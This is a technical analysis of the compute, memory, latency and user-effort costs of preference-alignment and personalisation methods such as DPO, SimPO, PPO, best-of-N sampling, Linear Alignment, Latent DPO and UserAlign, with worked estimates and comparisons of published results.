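Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that no single measure is enough, because a method can look efficient on one and inefficient on another. In one of their examples, splitting a network's large matrices into smaller ones removes up to 75% of its operations but can make it slower, because GPUs handle one large multiplication better than several small ones. Elapsed time and GPU-hours can also rank runs differently. A run that takes one hour on eight GPUs finishes sooner than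 one that takes six hours on a single GPU, but uses two more GPU-hours.

Even operation counts may not be comparable between papers. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the term has no universal definition.

### Operations for DPO and SimPO

A model's size and the amount of text it processes give a good estimate of the number of operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which calculates the model's output, therefore needs two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is six:

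forward pass = 2ND

training pass = 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which may be fewer than its total, and D is the number of tokens. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add a few per cent for short answers but much more for very long ones.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 60,000 preference pairs, and that each answer with its prompt has 500 tokens. The two answers in each pair bring the total to 60 million tokens, so ND is 4.2 × 10¹⁷. SimPO trains only the policy. DPO also needs a forward pass through the frozen starting model, usually called the reference model:

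SimPO = 6ND = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

DPO = 6ND + 2ND = 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

Converting operations to GPU-hours requires an assumption about utilisation, which *The Framework Tax* (2023) defines as the operations per second that the hardware achieves divided by its theoretical maximum. An H100 GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, DPO takes 2.3 GPU-hours and SimPO 1.75. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, DPO costs about $7 and SimPO about $5.

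The formula predicts that SimPO saves 25% of the computation. Meng and colleagues measured a run-time saving of roughly 20% on eight H100s. Both methods also spend time loading data and updating weights, which may explain why the measured saving was smaller.

DPO can also calculate the reference model's scores once, before training starts, and store them. This saves no operations in a single pass through the data, but over three passes it lowers DPO's total from 24ND to 20ND. SimPO needs 18ND for three passes, so its advantage shrinks from 25% to 10%. Stored scores work only if the answers stay the same, so they don't help a version of DPO that generates new answers during training.

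### Memory

Mixed-precision training does most calculations with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because rounding would erase many small updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages for each parameter.

| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
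| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training entirely with 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per parameter, so mixed precision saves no memory on these items. It does save memory on activations, the intermediate results used in the backward pass, which are not included in the total. A developer can discard activations and recompute them later, but this adds about 2ND operations.

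The reference model needs only its 16-bit weights, so before activations DPO takes 126 GB and SimPO takes 112 GB. This 11% saving is close to the measured one. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if it ran the reference model separately, but that this is not standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving for a model with 70 billion parameters at 70 to 140 GB, which is at most 11% of what DPO would need for a model of that size.

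LoRA affects memory use far more than the choice between DPO and SimPO does. If it trains 40 million added parameters and freezes the other 7 billion, the weights, gradients and optimizer averages take less than 15 GB instead of 112 GB. It also skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers the compute for a training pass to about 4ND. Switching off the added parameters recovers the starting model, so DPO with LoRA doesn't need a second copy of the model. Its total compute is about 6ND, the same as for SimPO without LoRA.

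### PPO and the cost of generation

PPO runs up to four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model for the KL penalty, and a value model, which estimates the expected reward. If all four are the same size, one forward pass through each takes 8ND operations in total, and training the policy and value models adds 12ND, for a total of 20ND. With N = 7 billion parameters and D = 60 million tokens, that is 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 5.8 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. PPO also needs 252 GB of memory, not counting activations.

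The GPU-hour estimate is much less reliable for PPO than for DPO. The GPU processes all the tokens of an answer at once in training, but in generation it produces them one at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, so it spends much of its time moving data. If generation reaches 20% utilisation, the PPO run takes 6.4 GPU-hours. At 2%, it takes 16.9, and generation accounts for more than two-thirds of the time despite needing only a tenth of the operations.

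Software alone can cause differences of this size. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that generating a batch of 1,024 answers took about 60 seconds on four A100 GPUs with a library designed for training, and 11.5 seconds on one A100 with a library designed for generation. The second library used about a twentieth of the GPU time.

Answer length is also hard to predict. According to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, the longest answers can be more than 20 times the median length. If every GPU must wait for the last answer before training continues, a few long answers determine the elapsed time.

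Adding up separately measured parts can also miss some of the cost. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates the cost of one training step with 2,048 answers from measurements on a single GPU. It calls this estimate a lower bound because the estimate leaves out reward scoring, communication between GPUs and copying new weights to the generating model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.6 million. Generating the answers cost about as much as training (43.8% and 43.5% of the total), and grading them took the other 12.7%. These shares shouldn't be applied to ordinary preference training, because the run included long programming tasks.

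### Asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that train the policy take turns, so each group is idle while the other runs. Asynchronous training runs both groups at once, so the policy learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself produced.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s, one for generation and seven for training. They used online DPO, in which the model generates two answers to each prompt and a reward model chooses between them. They then repeated the test with PPO. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with human-written ones. The table also includes their test on school mathematics and a test from *MOLT* (2026), which describes another training system.

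| Training | GPUs | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Quality, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, 8B chatbot | 8 H100 | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | win rate 57.2% and 57.2% |
| PPO, 8B chatbot | 8 H100 | 507 minutes | 446 minutes | win rate 53.0% and 52.6% |
| Online DPO, 1B model, mathematics | 4 L40S | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 52.2% and 52.6% correct |
| *MOLT*, 1.5B model, mathematics | 16, type not stated | 164.8 hours | 68.6 hours | 48.9% and 48.8% correct |

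Asynchronous training cut training time by 28% with online DPO on the chatbot task, but by only 12% with PPO. PPO also took more than twice as long as online DPO, which Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute to the value model. *MOLT* reports times for 12,000 updates but accuracy from halfway through, so its accuracy figures don't show that the final models were equally good.

Noukhovitch and colleagues calculate their speed gains in two different ways. They call the asynchronous chatbot run 38% faster, which is the share of time saved, based on times of 230 and 142 in their main results. The table uses the times from their appendix, which better match the durations they give for individual steps. They also call the mathematics run 68% faster, but that figure compares speeds, and the run saved 41% of the time. In an earlier test with a 2.8B model, they report a 25% gain, but only the asynchronous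 run used the faster generation library, so part of that gain comes from the software.

Learning from old answers can also make the policy worse. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained on progressively older answers, PPO's win rate fell sharply, while online DPO was the most robust of the methods they tested. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when answers are very old, a few examples dominate each update, which makes training erratic. A claim that asynchronous training is faster therefore needs a quality score from the end of the same run.

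### Costs outside the final run

The $7 for DPO doesn't include the cost of the preference labels. At the prices Soumik reported for model judges, labelling 60,000 pairs would cost between $60 and $900. If people did the work for 50 cents a pair, it would cost $30,000. A method that needs half as many labels could therefore save far more than one that halves the number of operations.

PPO also needs a reward model. Training one with 7 billion parameters on the same pairs takes another 6ND floating-point operations, or 1.75 GPU-hours. Noukhovitch and colleagues report times only for the last stage of training. Before that stage, they had GPT-4o label six pairs of answers for each of about 10,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the labelled pairs.

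Hyperparameter search can change which of two methods needs more compute. Meng and colleagues list four learning rates for every method, three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. Trying every combination would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO, or 28 and 84 GPU-hours in the example above, although each SimPO run uses fewer GPU-hours. Meng and colleagues don't say that they ran every combination, and a developer who can reuse published settings avoids most of this computation.

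Few papers report the compute used by failed and abandoned runs, and its share of the total varies too much for a standard allowance. In *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on model architecture, the reported experiments used about 3,700 GPU-hours and the unreported ones about 7,000. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes only about 1,000 of its original 48,000 GPU-hours to failed runs, tuning and pilots, but creating the training tasks took another 3,500 GPU-hours and $2,800. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for its final reinforcement-learning run and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. A method that trains a separate model for each user also repeats part of the computation each time.

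### Equal cost and equal quality

To compare methods at equal cost, researchers train each with the same budget and measure its win rate. To compare them at equal quality, they choose a target win rate and measure the cost of reaching it with each method. The two comparisons can favour different methods because some improve quickly and then stop improving, while others improve slowly at first but eventually reach a higher win rate.

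Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with a curve:

reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the reward before training, C is the computation spent, and A is the ceiling that the reward approaches. M is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods start at a win rate of 50% and B is 1 for both. Method E has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of its total gain in 5 GPU-hours. Method F has a ceiling of 70% but takes 40 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

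| GPU-hours | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| 20 | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| 40 | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| 80 | 59.4% | 63.3% |

With a budget of 20 GPU-hours, E is better than F. E also reaches a 55% win rate sooner, in 5 GPU-hours compared with about 13 for F. But F reaches 60% in 40 GPU-hours, and E never does. A paper that reports only one budget or one target can therefore favour either method, depending on which budget or target it chooses.

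In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200 GPUs, Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with small budgets were worse with large ones. Two ways of organising asynchronous training had similar ceilings, but one reached its ceiling much sooner. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a software detail can matter as much as the choice of method. For an 8B model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The rewards came from mathematics problems with known answers, so the curve may not describe preference training, where a policy can over-optimise its reward model.

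The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a larger model in the same experiments overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. That figure excludes the computation used for the larger model's initial training.

Researchers usually can't draw a cost curve from versions saved during one long run. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a version saved halfway is often worse than the result of a run planned to be half as long. Dehghani and colleagues also warn against claiming that a method nearly matches a rival at a fraction of the cost if nobody has tuned the rival for a smaller budget. Tuning both methods separately for each budget is fairer.

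*TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO that gives uncertain pairs less weight, compares training methods at equal quality. On eight A100s, reaching a win rate of 65% took 42 GPU-hours with TUR-DPO, 48 with DPO and 67 with PPO. The paper also mentions an overhead of about 15% relative to DPO. If that is the extra GPU time per step, TUR-DPO needed about 24% fewer steps than DPO, and would have looked slower in a comparison after equal numbers of steps.

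The paper's carbon figures are less reliable. It assumes 400 watts per GPU, 30% extra for the data centre and 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which gives 8.7 kg for TUR-DPO, 10.0 for DPO and 13.9 for PPO. The paper reports 8.7, 20.0 and 28.0, so its figures for DPO and PPO are about twice what they should be. Even the corrected figures add no information beyond the GPU-hours, because they assume that every GPU always draws its maximum rated power, and comparing energy use requires measured power.

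Using the same number of prompts doesn't make costs equal either. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three methods that generate new answers, XPO, INPO and DENPO, each with 20,000 prompts per round. For each prompt, XPO generates 16 answers and the other two generate 8. INPO needs 20 judge evaluations and the others need 16, while DENPO trains the policy in two stages instead of one. Each method therefore requires the most of one kind of work, so their ranking by total cost depends on the prices of generation, judging and training.

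Comparisons of training speed at equal quality should also measure quality by more than win rate. In one experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated four answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This method reached the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast, but the policy moved further from its starting model. A developer who limits KL divergence to protect other abilities might have to reject the faster run.

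## Measuring the cost per user and per answer

The DPO run in the previous section takes 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the trained model then needs no more computation per answer than before. Best-of-16 sampling avoids that run, but for every answer the policy generates 16 candidates and a reward model scores them. If both models have 7 billion parameters, this adds about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations to a typical answer, so after about 10,000 answers best-of-16 has used more computation than DPO. With personalised methods, training for one user helps only that user, so the comparison depends on how many answers each user requests.

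### Cost formulas

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. In the formulas below, the policy has P parameters, the reward model has R parameters, the prompt has L tokens, and the answer has T tokens.

ordinary answer = 2P(L + T)

best-of-N sampling = 2P(L + NT) + 2RN(L + T)

reward-guided decoding = 2P(L + T) + 2R(L + kT)

in-context personalisation = 2P(E + L + T)

separate adapter per user = 8PD/n + 2P(L + T)

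In best-of-N sampling, the policy processes the prompt only once, because it stores intermediate results for each prompt token (in the key-value cache) and reuses them for all N answers. The formula assumes the reward model processes the prompt again with each answer.

In reward-guided decoding, k is the number of candidate tokens that the reward model scores at each step. If the model scores all possible next tokens in one pass, k is 1. The formula assumes that the reward model has a cache too. Without one, a 7B reward model that scores ten candidates at every step of a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt must process about 3.75 million tokens, which takes 5.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

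E is the number of tokens that the user's examples add to the prompt. An adapter is a small set of added weights, such as LoRA's, that the developer trains for one user. D is the number of tokens in that user's training data, and n is the number of answers the user requests before the adapter needs retraining.

### When an adapter becomes cheaper

If a user supplies 150 preference pairs, and each answer with its prompt has 1,000 tokens, the training data has 300,000 tokens. DPO on a 7B model then takes 8 × 7 × 10⁹ × 300,000, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶, operations. This takes 42 seconds on an H100 at 40% utilisation and costs about 3.5 cents at $3 an hour. LoRA's backward pass needs less computation, which would lower this cost, and every break-even point below, by about a quarter.

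If later prompts and answers have 500 tokens each, an answer takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations with the adapter and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ with best-of-16. At that difference, the adapter saves as many operations as its training used after about 50 answers.

| Alternative to the adapter | Extra operations per answer | Answers until the adapter is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, 7B reward model | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 51 |
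| Best-of-16, 7B reward model that also caches the prompt | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 75 |
| Best-of-16, 0.5B reward model | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 139 |
| Reward-guided decoding, 10 candidates, 7B reward model | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 218 |
| 4,000 in-context tokens, not cached | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 300 |
| 4,000 in-context tokens, cached | 2.1 × 10¹² | about 8,000 |

A smaller reward model reduces the compute needed for scoring, but not for generating the 15 extra answers. Even if scoring took no compute, the break-even point would be 160 answers. A personal reward model also has to be trained. Training one with 7 billion parameters on the same 300,000 tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the adapter then uses less total compute after only 13 answers.

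Caching matters much more for in-context personalisation. Once the examples are cached, the only extra work is comparing each new token with the 4,000 stored ones, which takes little computation in a typical 7B model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. But the cache works only if the examples come first in the prompt and stay the same. Examples retrieved for each question change every time, so the model has to process them again.

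The break-even points also assume that the methods work equally well and that the user's tastes don't change. If the adapter needs retraining every month, the user has to request 50 answers a month for it to break even with best-of-16. 150 pairs is more than twice the median of 67 comparisons per person in Community Alignment.

### Waiting time, memory and batching

Operation counts predict waiting time poorly, because generation speed for one user depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the model's weights. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so it needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read the 14 GB of weights in a 7B model. It must do this for each token, which limits the speed to about 240 tokens per second. In those 4.2 milliseconds, the GPU could in theory do the calculations for about 300 tokens, so generating sixteen answers to one prompt in parallel can take little longer than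 generating one.

This spare capacity disappears on a busy server, which batches requests from many users so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Best-of-16 then uses capacity that could have produced 15 other answers. Speed tests need to cover both a single request and a full server.

The wait before the first word also differs between methods. The figures below are for a 7B model on an H100, and assume the maximum reading speed for generation and 40% utilisation for everything else.

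| Method | Wait before the first word | Extra memory per user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.02 seconds | none |
| Best-of-16, 7B reward model | 2.7 seconds | none if users share the reward model |
| 4,000 in-context tokens | 0.16 seconds without a cache | about 16 KB of text, or 2.1 GB of cached results |
| Adapter with 40 million parameters | 0.02 seconds once loaded | 80 MB |

Best-of-16 is slow to start because the system can't show anything until it has finished and scored all 16 answers. Reward-guided decoding starts sooner but produces each token more slowly. Some newer models need only a quarter as much cache memory per token, which would reduce the 2.1 GB to about 0.5 GB.

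Users with different adapters can share a batch because they all use the same main weights, but the GPU still has to read each user's adapter. With 100 users in a batch, this adds 8 GB of reads per step and raises the minimum step time from 4.2 to 6.6 milliseconds. Merging an adapter into the main weights avoids these reads, but the merged model can serve only one user.

### What best-of-N sampling gains

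If the same reward model selects the answer and judges the result, the win rate of best-of-N sampling against one ordinary answer follows from counting. Draw N + 1 answers from the policy, give N of them to best-of-N and keep one as the opponent. If there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-N loses only if the opponent has it, so:

win rate = N / (N + 1)

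With N = 16, this is the circular win rate of 94% described earlier, and doubling N to 32 raises it only to 97%. If the reward scores had a correlation of 0.5 with how much a user likes the answers, and both followed a normal distribution, the user would prefer the best-of-16 answer about 74% of the time.

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is an upper limit. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of answers that score below the chosen one. Ordinary sampling makes every value of u equally likely, while best-of-N gives it a density of N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers gives:

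KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84. The limit is exact only if the policy never gives the same answer twice. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the starting model gave the warm answer A 40% of the time. If A has the higher score, best-of-16 returns it 99.97% of the time, and the KL divergence is only 0.91.

### Linear Alignment and its re-test

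In *Linear Alignment*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) claimed better and more efficient alignment on both general and personalised data, without training or preference labels. Their method is a form of logit adjustment. It takes the difference between the token scores with and without a written preference, rescales it, multiplies it by a chosen step size and adds the result to the original scores.

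Suppose a gentle word scores 1.0 and a blunt one 1.5, and a note to write warmly changes these scores to 1.2 and 1.4. If these are the only two options, the note alone raises the gentle word's probability from 38% to 45%. Adding three times each score's change to the original scores, without the rescaling, raises it to 60%.

For general preferences, Gao and colleagues used Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B with prompts from HH-RLHF. They trained the DPO and PPO baselines on about 161,000 examples. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

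| Method | Win rate against the starting model, Vicuna | Win rate against the starting model, Mistral | Linear Alignment's win rate against it, Vicuna | Linear Alignment's win rate against it, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Alignment | 61.0% | 58.2% | – | – |
| Best-of-16 | 62.9% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Best-of-50 | 63.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| PPO | 57.8% | 59.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
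| DPO | 53.9% | 54.9% | 58.5% | 60.5% |

Linear Alignment and best-of-16 performed about equally well here. Best-of-16 did slightly better against the starting model, and Linear Alignment did slightly better in the direct comparison. Even with 500 prompts, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. Three human evaluators, voting on the same answers, also put Linear Alignment slightly ahead in the direct comparison. But Linear Alignment needs only about twice the computation of an ordinary answer, a twelfth of what best-of-16 needs with a 7B reward model.

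The lead over DPO is less informative because, as Gao and colleagues note, the starting models already wrote better answers than those in the training data, so DPO was learning from weak examples. Putting the written principle in the prompt takes less compute and also did fairly well. The prompt alone gave Vicuna a win rate of 57.5% against its unprompted version. With Qwen 72B, however, it gave only 50.5%, compared with 59% for Linear Alignment. Linear Alignment also lowered Mistral's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, from 51.1 to 41.7, although DPO lowered it further.

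The evidence on personalised data is much weaker. It comes from 536 questions written by GPT-4, each with four invented users and an answer for each user. The model has to pick the answer that suits a given user. Linear Alignment raised Mistral's accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2% and Llama 2 7B's from 53.8% to 57.1%. These scores measure whether a model can match an answer to a description of a user. The test didn't require the model to write personalised answers, and no real users judged the answers.

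Gao and colleagues measured 46 tokens per second for Vicuna on an A800 GPU and 42.4 with Linear Alignment, a loss of 8%. Memory use rose by 9%. They say the method roughly doubles the computation, but that the two passes can run together in one batch. They tested one request at a time, so the second pass could use idle capacity. On a full server, it would take capacity from other users' requests.

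When *Amulet* re-ran Linear Alignment as a baseline on an RTX 3090 Ti, Llama 2 7B took 101.3 milliseconds per token, nearly five times the 21.3 it took without adjustment. The unadjusted model used an optimised software library, while Linear Alignment ran on its original public code without efficient caching or parallel processing. The 8% loss and the fivefold slowdown therefore depend on the implementations as much as on the method.

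Amulet starts from the same two sets of scores but repeats the adjustment up to 60 times per token, using a formula that needs no further passes through the model. It took 112.8 milliseconds per token. The paper calls the added time negligible, which is fair compared with Linear Alignment but not with ordinary generation, since a 500-token answer would take 56 seconds instead of 11. RAIN, in which the model checks and revises its own drafts, would take 16 minutes.

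The quality tests combined four models, four sets of questions and four requested styles: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. A reward model scored how well the answers followed the instructions. Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the 64 combinations and Linear Alignment in 20%. With four other styles, including formal and sycophantic, Amulet led in 57.8% and Linear Alignment in 32.8%. Linear Alignment usually scored higher than requesting the style in the prompt, so the re-test supports that part of the original claim. The re-test did not include PPO, DPO or best-of-N sampling, so it can't confirm the original comparison with those methods.

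These styles are also instructions anyone could give, not the tastes of known users. Strong adjustment can make the text worse in ways that a score for following instructions may miss. For example, one of the verbose answers printed in *Amulet* uses the made-up word "unwavelmable" to describe the task of protecting one's data while travelling.

### Latent DPO and the number of users

In *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) do a large amount of training at the start so that each new user requires less. They first train a language model so that a hidden code of 32 numbers influences what it writes. For each new preference, they then train only a small encoder that sets the code. This second stage, Latent DPO, applies the DPO loss to pairs of codes, so it requires no computation in the large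 model.

GPT-2 continued film reviews and wrote dialogue, and GPT-J 6B summarised Reddit posts. The baselines included PPO and DPO with LoRA. Classifiers judged the reviews and dialogue, and GPT-3.5 judged the summaries. All training ran on eight A800 GPUs. Latent DPO scored 83.3, 63.4 and 56.0 on the three tasks, compared with 80.8, 62.0 and 55.1 for DPO with LoRA, and needed 80% to 90% less time for each new preference.

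The total cost depends on the number of preferences. Zhang and colleagues give these training times for Llama 3 8B on the dialogue task:

| Method | Hours before the first preference | Hours per preference | Total for 4 preferences | Total for 20 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA | 2.06 | 4.27 | 19.1 | 87.5 |
| Latent DPO | 26.22 | 0.63 | 28.7 | 38.8 |

Latent DPO took longer in total for the four preferences tested. It would be faster with seven or more preferences, or with eight or more if the 2.06 hours of ordinary fine-tuning must also be done first. It would need fewer operations with six or more.

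But in the dialogue task, these preferences are four intentions, such as asking questions or giving information, rather than individual users. Training for each one used 71,562 pairs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, a user with 150 pairs would take 32 seconds with LoRA and 5 seconds with Latent DPO. The time saved would then make up for the initial training only after about 3,200 users. The study doesn't test whether the encoder can learn a person's taste from so few pairs.

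LoRA could need less storage per user. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the large model's layers were enough for the encoder. In Llama 3 8B, two layers have about 440 million parameters, so a full copy of them for each user would take about 0.9 GB, compared with 80 MB for the adapter above.

In the study's human evaluation, on 688 summaries, Latent DPO had a win rate of 63.3% against the reference summaries, compared with 54.8% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that Latent DPO can learn a general preference. For individual users, the study shows that it saves training time once there are many preferences and plenty of data for each.

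### UserAlign and the user's effort

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, requires no training for each user but asks the user to compare answers. For each request, it follows these steps:

1. Generate a pool of 20 answers (or 40 images) and represent each as a list of numbers.
2. Estimate how much weight the user gives to each number, and find the answer that scores highest with those weights.
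3. Find the challenger that could beat this answer by the most, under any weights consistent with the user's choices so far.
4. Ask the user to choose between the two, and rule out all weights that contradict the choice.
5. Stop when no challenger could be better by more than a chosen threshold.

Changing the threshold changes the number of questions asked, so the researchers could plot the win rate against that number. The win rate compares each answer with the one that the same model gives at a temperature of zero. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the text answers and GPT-4o mini simulated the users. UserAlign reached high win rates with fewer questions than a baseline that asks about random pairs.

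A further experiment involved 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom followed their own taste while others played an assigned character. Each win rate for UserAlign and for random questions comes from 120 sessions.

| Task | Whose taste | Questions | Random answer from the pool | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | own | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
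| Food advice | own | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food advice | assigned | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images | own | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images | assigned | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the gain comes from asking any questions. Five random questions about food raised the win rate by about 30 points, and choosing the questions well added another 6. When people followed their own taste, UserAlign's lead over random questions was within the margin of error in both tasks. But averaged over the four results with the most questions, the lead was 7.9 points with a margin of error of 4.7, so choosing questions well probably helps.

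The experiment has no baseline that picks the best answer in the pool for people in general, so some of the gain may come from better answers rather than personal fit. People may also favour an answer because they have already chosen it several times. UserAlign assumes that users make no mistakes when choosing. If they make their usual choice 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten questions, and a mistake can rule out the user's true weights.

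Participants earned $1.80 for a session, which lasted 7.5 minutes on average. Sessions averaged 15 questions plus three final comparisons, so each comparison took about 25 seconds and cost about 10 cents. At that rate, ten questions would take a user about four minutes, far longer than generating the pool. The 150 pairs for the adapter would take about an hour and cost $15, over 400 times the cost of the computation.

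UserAlign also treats each request separately, so someone who answers ten questions per request will have made 150 comparisons after 15 requests, as many as the adapter needs in total. The method suits occasional, important choices, such as picking an image for a poster, better than everyday conversation.

### Plotting quality against cost

Researchers can compare these methods by plotting cost on the horizontal axis and win rate on the vertical axis. They should test every method on the same users and prompts, against the same opponent and with the same independent judge. Each method should run at several settings, for example best-of-N with N at 4 and 16, or UserAlign with 5 and 10 questions. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the methods that no other method dominates.

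For personalised methods, the front depends on how many answers each user requests. The costs in this example come from the formulas above, while the win rates are invented.

| Method | Win rate | Cost per answer for 10 answers | Cost per answer for 100 answers | Cost per answer for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 in-context tokens, not cached | 57% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
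| Best-of-4 | 56% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 61% | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Adapter | 60% | 169.4 | 18.2 | 3.1 |

Compute is given in units of 10¹³ operations. In-context examples dominate best-of-4 in every column. With 10 answers per user, best-of-16 dominates the adapter because it performs better and uses less compute. With 100 answers, both are on the Pareto front. With 1,000 answers, the adapter also dominates in-context examples, and only someone who needs the last percentage point would choose best-of-16.

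*Amulet* provides enough data to plot quality against speed, because its speed test used Llama 2 7B writing creative answers, one of the combinations in its quality test.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 21.3 | 0.32 |
| Style requested in the prompt | 21.5 | 0.33 |
| Beam search, which keeps 16 partial answers in play | 37.2 | 0.32 |
| Linear Alignment | 101.3 | 0.39 |
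| Amulet | 112.8 | 0.45 |

Requesting the style in the prompt dominates beam search, and the other four methods are on the Pareto front. Linear Alignment's position depends heavily on the software. If it slowed generation by 8%, as its developers measured, it would take about 23 milliseconds per token and be a far more attractive choice.

Both measures also have margins of error. If two methods' win rates differ by less than the margin, the one that uses fewer resources may perform at least as well, but the data can't confirm it. Researchers need separate plots for operations, waiting time, memory and the user's time, unless they convert all four to dollars. At 10 cents per comparison, a plot in dollars would mainly show how many comparisons each method needs from the user.
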